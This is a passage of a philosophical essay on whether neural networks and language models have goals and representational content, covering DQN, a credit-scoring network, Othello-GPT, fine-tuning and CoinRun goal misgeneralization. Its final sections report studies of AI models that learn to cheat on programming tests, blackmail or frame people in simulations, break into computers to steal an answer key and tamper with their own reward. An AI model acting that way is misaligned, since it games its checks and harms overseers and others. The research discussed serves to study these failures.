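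The account also excludes most systems that learn which of several slot machines pays best, because their choices earn rewards but don't change the situation they face next. This is awkward, because a pigeon that pecks a key for grain seems to be in much the same position. Butlin could reply that a pigeon's brain can probably pass credit back through a sequence of actions, even if this task doesn't require it. The pigeon would then qualify because of how it learns rather than what it has learned on this occasion.

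### A copy with a different past

Once DQN has learned a game, engineers can record what it does in each situation and use supervised learning to train a second network to make the same moves. If this works perfectly, the copy also climbs the ladder and grabs the key. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent. DQN climbs because climbing leads to the key. That fact explains the copy's climbing only through the recordings, since the copy's own training would have gone the same way even if the recorded moves had achieved nothing.

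Engineers often stop a system's training before they put it to use, and Butlin holds that a system frozen in this way is still an agent. DQN's ability to go on learning is therefore not the only reason it is the better candidate. If the designers of the game moved the key, a frozen DQN and its copy would both keep climbing the ladder for nothing. In Butlin's view they differ only in their pasts, as Davidson and Swampman do, and Butlin accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first.

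Butlin relies on history because present workings don't seem to distinguish DQN from AlexNet, since neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. But their workings may differ in a way that matters, because DQN chooses its moves by comparing estimates of future reward, and AlexNet has no such estimates. A copy trained only on DQN's moves need not have them either. If engineers also trained the copy to reproduce the estimates, it would choose its moves as DQN does, and it would be harder to deny that it had a goal.

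Copying a behavior probably doesn't always lose its goal, either. If a young ape learns to crack nuts by imitating its mother and gets every movement right the first time, it would be strange to say that only the mother is trying to get food. The ape presumably wants the nut already, whereas the copy of DQN may not want anything. But then the difference depends on what else is going on inside the imitator, as well as on how it learned the movements.

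Shea, in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2026), proposes a condition on how a system works now, which is that an agent shouldn't keep undermining its own efforts. For example, someone at a party may want both to eat and to impress their friends. If they hold back at the buffet to look polite and a minute later pile up their plate, they may achieve neither aim. Agents therefore need a fairly consistent way to trade off their goals, and they need it more as their ways of choosing actions become more complex. Shea treats the condition as a matter of degree.

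People who ascribe goals purely on the basis of behaviour, as Dennett does, can ascribe them only to systems that behave fairly coherently. Shea's point applies to those who, like him, think representations are real internal states. On their view, a system could contain many states that each represent a goal and still behave chaotically.

DQN seems to meet Shea's coherence condition easily, since the game's score measures everything it could gain on a single scale. Its copy would be just as coherent, so the condition doesn't distinguish DQN from the copy.

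### Names in a chatbot's answers

The recent article *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends the older view that a machine's states mean what its makers intend. It replies to Steffen Koch, who had argued that when a chatbot writes "Einstein", the name refers to Einstein because it continues a chain of uses that goes back to him. Saul Kripke used such chains to explain how a person can talk about Einstein while believing only that he invented the atomic bomb. The article argues that a chatbot doesn't take over names from other speakers in this way, because its training uses sentences only as data about which words tend to follow which.

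*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* nevertheless holds that the chatbot's sentences can be true or false, because its designers meant it to produce true and relevant answers. In Millikan's terms, producing such answers is a proper function of the chatbot. Likewise, a thermostat that displays the temperature as 70.3 degrees can display a truth without having intentions. On this view, a chance duplicate of the chatbot, which nobody had designed or trained, would not say anything true.

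However, the intention to produce true answers is too general to determine by itself whether "Tom Jones" in a given answer refers to the singer or to the hero of Fielding's novel, and the designers never thought about most of the people a chatbot mentions. The article's solution is that the chatbot treats names rather like detailed descriptions built up from its training texts. But this brings back the difficulty Kripke raised. If most of those texts had credited Einstein with somebody else's work, the description might fit the other person better, yet the answer would presumably still be about Einstein, and false. A chain of uses explains this more easily. The designers' intention may help explain why the chatbot's answers count as assertions at all, but the history of the words seems to do more to determine whom those answers are about.

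### Lucie's credit score

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, also look beyond the designer. They are *externalists*, meaning they think content depends on things outside a system, such as its causal history. They argue that existing externalist theories are too closely tied to human beings, and try to restate them abstractly enough that they could also apply to machines. For instance, they adapt Kripke's approach to explain why a machine's output is about high risk, and use teleosemantics to explain how the machine could apply that description to a particular person.

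In their main example, Lucie applies for a mortgage. A neural network called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550, and the bank turns her down. SmartCredit began as a general network that could have learned to predict people's politics or their favourite films. Its engineers trained it on millions of old cases, each with a score from a human assessor, and adjusted its connections to bring its scores closer to the assessors'.

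The engineers wanted SmartCredit to measure people's creditworthiness, but training favoured agreement with the assessors, who can misjudge it. Suppose the assessors always marked down people who had moved house often, although such people repaid their loans as reliably as anyone else. SmartCredit learns to do the same. Lucie has moved six times. She would have repaid the loan, but an assessor would have given her exactly 550.

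| What determines the content | What "550" is about | Is it right about Lucie? |
|---|---|---|
| The designers' intention | Her creditworthiness | No |
| The effect that training favoured | The score an assessor would give her | Yes |
| The present owner's purposes (Dennett) | At the bank, her creditworthiness | No |
| Why people copy the program (Preston) | Depends on what buyers have valued it for | Depends |
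| A causal chain through the assessors' scores | What those scores were about, her creditworthiness | No |

On Dennett's view, if the bank gave SmartCredit to a researcher studying the assessors' prejudices, the score of 550 would instead be about what an assessor would have said, and it would be right. On Butlin's account, SmartCredit has no goal on either reading of the score, because its training never rewarded a score for its later effects.

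The case for the second row is that the error depended only on the assessors' scores, not on creditworthiness itself. SmartCredit would have learned the same thing if the assessors had given the same scores to mislead the bank. One can reply that the assessors were trying to judge who would repay, and that the engineers chose their scores for this reason. The training history therefore supports two different contents, depending on how far back we trace it.

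For the published score, it seems reasonable to prefer creditworthiness as its content, because the bank and its customers use the number that way and would want to correct it if they knew about Lucie. The designers' intention helps much less with the parts inside the network. When Lucie asks what it means that one neuron in the middle has produced the number 13,483, the bank tells her that it means nothing in particular. No engineer had a job in mind for that neuron. But suppose its output rises when applicants have moved often, and training kept its connections because lowering those applicants' scores brought them closer to the assessors' scores. A selected-effects theorist can then say that the neuron's function is to lower such applicants' scores, and that it performed this function when it helped to turn Lucie down.

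## What training selects for in neural networks and language models, 2023–2026

The neuron that lowered Lucie's score has a selected-effect function only if training is a kind of selection. Engineers train most neural networks, including language models, by gradient descent, which seems rather unlike any process that frogs or pigeons undergo.

### One step of gradient descent

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, it does this for a huge amount of human-written text. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model to make the token that came next more probable.

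Suppose the text is "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius", and the model has got as far as "at". To keep the arithmetic simple, imagine that a single number in the model, the weight *w*, fixes the probability of "100" as *p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*w*)). The *loss*, *L*, measures how bad the prediction was. It equals −ln *p*, which is 0 if the model was certain of "100" and grows as *p* gets smaller. Gradient descent changes the weight by the rule

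*w*(new) = *w* − η · d*L*/d*w*

where d*L*/d*w* is the rate at which the loss changes as *w* increases, and η is a small number called the learning rate.

If *w* starts at 0, *p* is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. The derivative d*L*/d*w* is *p* − 1, or −0.5, so increasing *w* would reduce the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 0 − 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.05. The probability of "100" rises to 0.512, and the loss falls to 0.668. A real model has billions of such weights, and the program adjusts them together.

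A pigeon has to try pecking, and usually some useless movements too, before it can learn to peck. The training program changed the model's weight from 0 to 0.05 without first testing a worse value, such as −0.05, because it could calculate from the existing weight which direction would help. The model did not compete with a second model, and nothing copied the weight. Companies do copy models, but only after training.

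Gradient descent is more like selection in how it explains why a weight keeps its value. Once *w* is high enough to make "100" almost certain, further steps hardly change it. The weight stays where it is because of its effect on the model's predictions. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) rely on this similarity in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, arguing that training tends to keep weights that reduce error, much as evolution tends to keep traits that increase fitness. They conclude that a pattern of weights has a function, which depends on its role in reducing the loss.

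Goldstein and Levinstein call it a crucial difference that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes weights in the direction of lower loss. But they don't think this matters to teleosemantics, because both processes give us a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. They kept this argument when they published the paper in 2026.

 

A selected-effects theorist would probably want more than a goal, since Newton's method has one in the same sense.

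How much the difference matters depends on the theory. It doesn't matter for Millikan's, because derived functions don't depend on random variation, and the colour change in her chameleon example is also directed. Shea requires only that feedback about results help explain what the system now does. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) finds Shea's theory useful because it doesn't tie functions to biological evolution alone. Directed change may even be an advantage for Dretske's theory, because gradient descent explains why a particular network has its connections, whereas he denied that natural selection explains why an individual frog has its wiring.

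Theories that require real competitors are harder to apply to gradient descent. It does not meet Hull and colleagues' definition of selection, because it copies nothing. Garson requires only that some members of a population persist better than others, and that the members affect each other's chances. A network might contain such a population. If one internal feature already predicts "100" well, the loss is close to 0, and training hardly adjusts a second feature that could have made the same prediction. Kamin's rats similarly learned nothing about a light when a noise already predicted the shock. Many engineers also use *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a connection lasts only if gradient descent keeps restoring it. Some connections therefore survive because of what they do, and partly at the expense of others. It is less clear how much of a network's learning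 works like this.

### An octopus and a kettle

Even if training is selection, it might select only for skill with words. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained on text alone can't connect words with things. They imagined two people on separate islands who talk by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually starts replying in place of one of them. It has never encountered a coconut, so its signal "coconut" doesn't seem to be about coconuts, however sensible its replies are.

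Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argued in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models can escape the octopus's predicament. The vectors in the title are the lists of numbers that a model computes with. The published version (2026) sets two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

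They think the informational condition is fairly easy to meet. People write as they do partly because of how the world is, so a model trained on their writing has an indirect link to what they wrote about. Most people's link to enriched uranium is indirect too, and they can still think about it. But people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or false, so a word is a poor sign that the thing it names is nearby. It can still be a good sign of general facts, such as the temperature at which water boils.

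The condition about selection is harder to meet. Suppose someone in La Paz, about 3,600 metres above sea level, asks a chatbot how hot the water in their kettle will be when it boils. The chatbot replies, "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius," but at that height it boils at about 88. Suppose also that nearly everyone who writes about kettles, even in La Paz, gives the figure as 100, and that the people who rated the chatbot's answers during its training believed this too. By the conventions of English, the reply is a false answer to the question. Whether the state inside the model that produced the reply is also wrong depends on what that state is about.

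### Pretraining: water or words?

Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about pretraining is the more tentative part of their case. The same fact can be described in many ways. A text might say that water boils at 100 degrees, that its boiling point is 212 degrees Fahrenheit, or that a thermometer in a boiling pan stopped at 100. A model could store each wording separately, but representing the fact behind them all would take fewer resources. Training should therefore favour states that track such facts, at least in some domains, even though the model is trained only to predict tokens.

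*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), by contrast, uses teleosemantics to argue that the selection history of current models poses a serious problem for the claim that they represent the world. It holds that after pretraining, their internal states represent *co-occurrence statistics*, meaning which words tend to appear together. The state behind the chatbot's reply would then mean something like "'100' is the likeliest continuation here". That would be correct given what people write about kettles, even in La Paz, where water boils below 100°C.

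*Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, a talk by Mallory, deals with a much simpler system. According to Umeå University's summary, it applies teleosemantics to Word2Vec, a 2013 program that gives each word a vector. In one version of Word2Vec, the mechanism that uses a word's vector during training has the function of predicting the words around it. If we apply a consumer-based theory like Millikan's, the vector for "boils" is about the words that tend to appear near it, such as "water" and "kettle". That vector can't be wrong about La Paz, because the program gives "boils" the same vector in every sentence. Engineers often reuse such vectors for other tasks, however, and a new consumer with its own training history could give them a different content.

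One reply to the co-occurrence view is that a model may represent the world as a means of predicting words. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that some grasp of physics would help a model predict the text of a physics book. Natural selection favours a frog's visual states only to the extent that they help frogs leave descendants, but nobody concludes that the states are about descendants. So we can't infer a state's content from the quantity that training reduces.

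This is a good reply, but the frog and the model differ in an important way. Ancestral frogs would have starved if the small, dark things around them had stopped being food, even if the things had looked the same. But if water had boiled at 90 degrees while people went on writing "100", pretraining would have gone exactly as it did, because the text alone determined every adjustment. Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that people write "100" because water at sea level does boil at about that temperature, so the water still belongs in a fuller explanation of the training. This answer doesn't help with La Paz, where by assumption the writers were wrong, and a state that tracked their shared mistake would have predicted their text better than one that tracked the water.

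### Othello without a board

The best-known evidence that pretraining produces more than word statistics comes from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". The training data didn't include the rules or a picture of the board, but the model learned to assign high probabilities to legal moves. The researchers also left out of its training all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, then tested it on games with that opening. It did equally well, so it can't just have memorised games.

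The researchers then trained *probes*, separate programs that predict something about a network's input from its internal activity. The probes classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. This result alone doesn't show that the model uses that information, because a good enough probe might have extracted the list of moves from the activity and computed the position itself.

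So the researchers changed the activity directly. In a simplified version of the experiment, a number inside the model is 1 when a square is black, 0 when it is empty and −1 when it is white. An experimenter changes the 1 to −1 and sees which moves the model then predicts. In the real experiment, the predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when no legal series of moves could have produced it. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the model sorts discs into "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than black and white. This makes sense for predicting legal moves, because the same rules then work for both players.

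Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these states in the Othello model have the function of carrying information about the board, because carrying it helped the model predict moves during training. The case for this is strong, but it doesn't extend easily to text about the physical world. The moves in a game of Othello completely determine the position, so a state that tracks the position will always match one that tracks what follows from the list of moves, whereas what people write about water doesn't determine when it boils. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves say that the rules of Othello are rather like a grammar, which allows some sequences of moves and forbids others. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that games are a special case, and expect pretraining to produce content about the world only in limited domains.

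Goldstein and Levinstein's 2026 version cites evidence that Othello-GPT makes its predictions from the position using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones. This evidence bears more on how the model uses its representation of the board than on whether it has one. In a 2024 study of games, navigation and logic puzzles, Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that models could do well on standard tests but differ in how coherent their internal models were. Goldstein and Levinstein also describe transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that learned to track the hidden state of the process generating their data. These networks seemed to encode more about possible futures than their training required. This is a difficulty for a selected-effects theory, because training can't have selected a state for carrying information that made no difference to the loss.

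*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) uses small language models as "laboratory organisms" to study what training selects for. Researchers can observe the relevant quantities directly in these models, whereas with Othello-GPT they could only infer from the finished network what had mattered during training.

### Maps inside a model

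Researchers have also found map-like structures in models trained on ordinary text. For example, words for similar colours produce similar patterns of activity. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns against concluding that these models represent colours, because the way people use words like "turquoise" and "navy" also mirrors the relations between the colours. A model might be using the match between its states and the words, and the match with the colours might be only a side effect.

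Following Shea, Williams holds that a structural match can provide content only if the model *exploits* it. The model's processing must be sensitive to its internal structure, and its success must depend on how well that structure matches the thing represented. If the neurons in someone's brain differed slightly in colour, their colours might happen to match some pattern in the world, but the brain's processing wouldn't be sensitive to the colours.

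There is some evidence of sensitivity in language models. Jack Merullo and colleagues gave models questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" and found that, at a certain stage, the network added a particular vector to its activity, which changed the answer it favoured from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while the model was processing "China", it tended to favour "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so adding this vector can't be the whole mechanism.

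It is harder to tell whether the model's success depends on real capitals or on what people write about them. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków, but the news hasn't spread and most people still write "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict the most likely word. Williams uses the model's training to decide which task it has, and says that pretraining disposes the model to produce likely continuations.

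The same analysis applies to the kettle in La Paz. Suppose the model arranges cities internally by altitude and gives lower boiling points for higher ones, but places La Paz near sea level. If its task is to give true answers, the mismatch between this placement and the city's real altitude explains its failure, and the model has misrepresented the altitude. If its task is to predict what people write, there is no failure to explain. Williams's approach, unlike the co-occurrence view, allows the same structure to gain content about the world when further training gives the model a new task.

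### Fine-tuning: truth or approval?

This further training is called *fine-tuning*. Coelho Mollo and Millière base their main argument on fine-tuning that uses people's preferences. In their simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and choose the more truthful one. Training then makes the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. Internal states that help the model give true answers survive this process because they carry information about the world. The model can still make things up, just as a frog can still snap at pellets, because a state needs only to have the function of tracking the facts, even if it performs that function badly.

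Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is too marginal to determine whether a model's states have content, since models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that having content doesn't depend on being impressive, since simple animals have states with content and a complicated system could produce impressive results without having such states. Their reply seems right, because a small change in training could alter what counts as a mistake without making the model much more capable.

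Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that fine-tuning still trains a model to predict tokens, so any beliefs it gave the model would be about tokens. But describing training by the output it shapes tells us little about content, just as saying that a pigeon was trained to move its neck tells us little about what the pigeon represents. On a teleological theory, content depends on why some outputs are reinforced and others aren't, and after fine-tuning the explanation includes how judges assessed the outputs.

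That raises the same problem as SmartCredit, which learned to agree with its assessors even where they were wrong. If the model gives "100 degrees" and "88 degrees" as answers to the La Paz question, a judge who has measured the temperature there will choose 88, but one who remembers only the usual figure will choose 100. Training will then make the chosen answer more probable.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that fine-tuning shifts what a model's states represent towards the beliefs people express in texts and in their ratings of answers. On this view, the state behind "100 degrees" correctly represents something like "people hold that water boils at 100 degrees". The paper doesn't take this to show that models are incompetent, because it holds that a model may not need to represent the world to understand things.

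The judge's belief, like the image on the frog's retina, is a nearer link in the causal chain, and that alone can't make it the content. But frogs got no food from accurate retinal images of inedible things, whereas a model is reinforced for matching a judge's belief whether or not that belief is true. Where judges check the facts, their approval depends on the facts, so it is reasonable to say that training selected for accuracy. Where they all share an untested belief, as in La Paz, that belief explains the model's answer better than the actual boiling point does. A single model may therefore have some states whose function is to track the world and others whose function is to match opinion, depending on how people judged its answers on each subject.

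### A borrowed connection

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the important question is how a state connects with the thing it refers to. But Cojocariu thinks they haven't answered it, because both of their conditions rely on people's connection with that thing. The model's states are causally linked to water because they descend from texts by people who had dealt with water. Its selection history involves water only through human raters, who already have thoughts about it. On this view, the chatbot's state isn't wrong about the kettle in its own right, and we call it wrong because we judge it by our own connection with kettles.

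Fodor made a similar objection to Dretske's appeal to a teacher, whose intention to reward the right answers already had content. The objection is serious for anyone who wants to explain where content first came from. Coelho Mollo and Millière have a more modest aim. They ask whether a model's states have content that doesn't depend on how anyone interprets them, and they say the states can have it even if other minds helped to produce it. A child who learns about uranium at school also borrows a connection to it from other people, but the child's thoughts are about uranium whether or not anybody interprets them.

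The comparison with the child is only partly convincing. The child can connect what the teacher says about uranium with rocks and metals it has handled, whereas a model trained only on text has handled nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that the model's complete dependence on people differs substantially from the biological case. This dependence doesn't rule out a connection to uranium borrowed from people, but it leaves the model fewer ways to detect errors in what it borrows.

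### The same numbers with another past

Coelho Mollo and Millière make content depend on history, so they face a version of the Swampman problem. Suppose engineers fill a new model with random weights that happen to match exactly those of a fully trained chatbot. They say that the new model's states are about nothing, though even a little fine-tuning would start to change that. They also consider a model that has had only pretraining but happens to end up with the weights of a fine-tuned one. Its states have whatever content pretraining can provide, but lack the content that fine-tuning gave the other model.

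All these models will give the same reply about the kettle in La Paz, by the same internal steps, but only some of them will be wrong about water. Another proposed aim for a theory of content is to help predict what happens when researchers intervene on a model's states, as they did with Othello-GPT. History can't help with those predictions here, because identical models respond identically to every intervention. It can only help to say which responses are mistakes and why the trained model has these weights.

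A model's training history might also give its states contents that people have no words for. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that these contents may be partly or wholly "alien", because a model's training is so unlike a human life. Othello-GPT's "mine" and "yours" are a mild example. The state behind "100 degrees" might be about some mixture of water, beliefs and words that doesn't match our categories but happened to help reduce the loss. If so, asking which of our descriptions fits it may be as unhelpful as asking whether the pigeon's state means "red" or "round".

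### Cameras and robot arms

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system's internal states to be about things in the world. CLIP takes in images of real kettles, but its training rewarded only matching pictures with their captions, so it is doubtful that any of its states has the function of tracking kettles. SayCan combines a language model with a robot. The language model breaks an instruction into steps for the robot to carry out, but it doesn't learn from whether the steps succeed, so the robot's body adds nothing to what the language model's states are about.

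More recent systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, train on images, language and movements together. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that at least some of these systems' internal states persist because they help the systems choose actions that change the world in the intended way. For example, a robot in La Paz, where water boils well below 100 degrees, might learn to make tea and be rewarded only when there is hot tea in the cup. If it waits for the water to reach 100 degrees before pouring, the kettle boils dry and the robot gets no reward, whatever people have written or believe about boiling points. If the reward came instead from someone rating the robot's account of what it had done, it would again depend on what people believe.

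## Trained agents whose rewards fit more than one goal, 2021–2026

If a robot gets a reward only when there is hot tea in the cup, the reward depends on the tea rather than on anyone's opinion of it, but it may still fit more than one goal. If the cup always stands on the same tray, the robot could earn every reward by pouring tea into whatever is on the tray.

The best-known experiment on this problem uses the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, must get past enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for touching a coin at the far right. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels and then moved the coin to a random place in each test level. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In the 2022 version of their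 paper, they called this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but earns little reward because it seems to be using them for a different goal.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent, by bumping into it on the way. The trained agent's small advantage could come from its skill at staying alive. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

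Varying the coin's position during training made the agent much less likely to miss it. When Koch and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent ran to the end without it about a third as often as before. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to learn to collect them anywhere.

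*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a maze level in which a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese on a dish. The shortest path to both is the same, so the reward can't favour the goal of reaching the cheese over the goal of reaching the dish. Moving the dish away from the cheese normally makes the level "distinguishing". But if walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, no route earns a reward, so the level still favours neither goal.

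In one of Koch and colleagues' maze experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow gem and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star. This is much like the pigeon's red, round key, except that the agent strongly preferred colour. The rewards can't explain that preference, since colour and shape had always gone together. Koch and colleagues attribute it to the network's *inductive biases*, its tendencies to learn some patterns more readily than others. A follow-up, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), used a yellow line instead of a gem, and points out that going for the colour is a misgeneralization if the designer wanted the agent to find lines. It would not be one if the designer wanted the agent to find yellow things.

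### Has the CoinRun agent made a mistake?

Suppose the agent has run past the coin and is jumping against the wall. Some internal state caused it to go there, and philosophers could give three verdicts on that state's content.

On one interpretation, the state wrongly represents the coin as being at the end of the level. Millikan's and Shea's theories seem to support this. Running to the end earned rewards during training only because the coin was there, so an explanation of the agent's success has to mention the coin. Papineau could add that getting the coin is the result that learning favoured.

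However, if the game had given the reward for touching the end wall instead, the agent would have had practically the same training and learned the same thing. It therefore made almost no difference to the agent that the program tied the reward to the coin. Shea could reply that the coin did in fact trigger the rewards. That is true, but it matters less here than in the pigeon's case, because grain feeds the pigeon, whereas the coin only produces a number for the agent.

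On another view, the state represents the end of the level, and the agent has succeeded in getting there. This fits Neander's theory if the network learned to respond to the end of the level rather than the coin. The drawback is that the agent has then made no mistake, even if it earns almost no reward, and any mistake was made by the people who designed its training.

Koch and colleagues also say that the agent learned to reach the end of the level, but they borrow Dennett's idea that a system has a goal if ascribing the goal helps to predict what the system does. They don't assume that anything inside the agent represents that goal, so the verdict that the agent represents the end of the level goes beyond their claim.

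The remaining verdict is that the content is indeterminate. If content depends only on what the rewards favoured, this is true of the original agent, because no training level rewarded getting the coin without also rewarding a run to the end. On the same view, an agent that met randomly placed coins in 2 per cent of its levels makes a mistake if it runs past a coin, because in those 2,000 or so levels the rewards favoured getting the coin. The two agents could therefore make identical moves in the same level, and only the second would be wrong.

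On Buckner's theory, which bases content on future learning, what the state represents depends on where the agent is. In the original levels, further learning would never separate the coin from the end of the level. In the test levels, rewards for touching the coin would probably teach the agent to go after it, so the state would be about the coin.

### What the network's insides show

Researchers can look inside the agent to see what it responds to. Its network has two outputs. The *actor* chooses the next move, and the *critic* helps train the actor by estimating how much reward is still to come. In the later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

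The agent then played levels where it could pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent guided by the critic would have stopped there. The actual agent went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it reached one. The critic apparently tracks the wall, while the actor just goes right.

This counts against one version of the first verdict, that the agent locates the coin but then fails to reach it. It also suggests that "the end of the level" is a poor description of what the actor tracks, and adds "further right" to the possible contents. But it doesn't refute Millikan's or Shea's theories, according to which the frog's firing is about food even though pellets also trigger it.

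Engineers can find out more about a trained network by inspecting it than experimenters can about a pigeon by testing it. A test may teach the pigeon something new, but engineers can switch off a network's learning before they test it. They could also save copies of the network during training and use them to find out which features were driving its moves when it was rewarded. That would be strong evidence of what the network learned to respond to, which is what matters for content on Neander's theory. It wouldn't show whether content depends on what the network responded to or on what made its responses successful.

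The critic is an easier case than the actor because it was trained to estimate future reward. An agent that stays at the wall with the coin behind it will get no reward, so a high estimate there is wrong, whatever the actor's state represents. Coelho Mollo and Millière have suggested that a theory of content for AI may need to let different components acquire content through different histories. They had in mind language models combined with memory and tools, but this small game-playing agent seems to need such a theory too.

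### The same answers with a different instruction

Koch and colleagues changed what their agent learned by moving the coin. Researchers have also changed what language models learn, without changing the answers the models are trained on. In *inoculation prompting*, they add an instruction during training that asks the model to show the trait they don't want it to acquire, and remove the instruction after training.

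Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. With ordinary training, the model picked up both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals. When they included an instruction to capitalise instead, it answered in Spanish with hardly any capitals.

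An experiment by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, is closer to CoinRun. They trained models to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4 by how favourable they were. In the training data, every review that mentioned the restaurant's ambience had a score of 3 or 4, and every other review had 2 or less. A model could therefore do fairly well by looking for mentions of ambience, much as the CoinRun agent could do well by running right. When tested on reviews with the opposite pattern, models did much better if their training prompts had included an instruction to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambience. The best such instruction restored most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern. Instructions about an irrelevant concept, such as shoe size, helped much less.

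*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) calls the effect "explaining away". Suppose a model would cheat on a programming task 1 per cent of the time, and a model that fully followed the feedback would cheat 90 per cent of the time. The pressure to change is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities, ln(0.9 / 0.01), or about 4.5. If an instruction to cheat raises the initial rate to 50 per cent, the logarithm falls to ln(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.6. Because the instruction already accounts for most of the cheating, training pushes the model much less towards cheating unprompted. This resembles the blocking that Kamin found in rats.

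These results matter for theories that base content on selection. In the restaurant experiment, the reviews and scores were the same with and without the instruction, and no added example separated ambience from quality. If a state's function depended only on which answers training favoured, both models should have acquired the same functions. A selected-effects theorist can say that functions also depend on which internal states produced those answers. With the instruction, the model's existing tendency to follow instructions could produce the link with ambience, so the model had less need to learn that link in training. This is a philosophical interpretation of behavioural experiments. The experimenters make no claim about functions, and a difference in behaviour doesn't prove a difference in content.

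### Learning to cheat

Tan, Wichers and their colleagues used supervised learning, whereas Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied rewards. They gave a language model 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that a correct program would fail. The model could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. Learning to cheat made the model more willing to blackmail people or frame a colleague for misconduct in simulated situations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this spread from one bad habit to many *emergent misalignment*.

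Jose and Stastny combined ten measures of such behaviour into one score. Five models that had learned to cheat without a special instruction scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Five others, whose prompts said that cheating was acceptable in this case, also cheated but scored very similarly to models that had never learned to cheat. This comparison is less controlled than the supervised experiments, because a model learning from rewards writes its own answers, and the instruction can change what it tries. Jose and Stastny also report that another team found no measurable benefit from the technique in the models it tested.

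They then tried to provide the same protection in advance by training models on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. These models spoke well of cheating, even when challenged, and approved of their own cheating answers. But after learning to cheat for rewards, they scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the models without protection. A model's statements about cheating can therefore be a poor guide to what it will learn from being rewarded for it. Buckner thinks content should help predict how a learner will change, so he would have reason to doubt that these models had acquired the belief they expressed.

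Inoculation may also hide a disposition instead of preventing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that inoculated models behaved well in standard tests but could misbehave when a prompt resembled the instruction used in training, even if the prompt meant the opposite. Training on the model's own answers, or with written reasoning included, reduced this problem but didn't remove it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that inoculation gives only partial protection against cheating for rewards, and that part of its effect may come from tying behaviour to any fixed prompt. The irrelevant instructions in the restaurant experiment suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. But to the extent that it is right, an inoculated model has learned to cheat when a certain cue is present, so it would be misleading to say simply that the model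 has or lacks the goal of cheating.

A much larger experiment raises the same difficulty. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one of Anthropic's large models in 80 environments where they knew it could cheat. After this training, the model attacked other organisations' computers in simulations to steal an answer key, which it had never done before. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. When there was no obvious grader and misbehaviour would bring no reward, it appeared to behave well.

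Qi and colleagues conclude that the model seeks reward on its current task. That describes its behaviour well, but satisfying a grader and getting a high score would normally have occurred together during training, like reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. The model would also tamper with its own reward function, which could raise its score without satisfying anyone. This suggests that the model now pursues the score, but doesn't settle what its internal states came to represent while the two occurred together.
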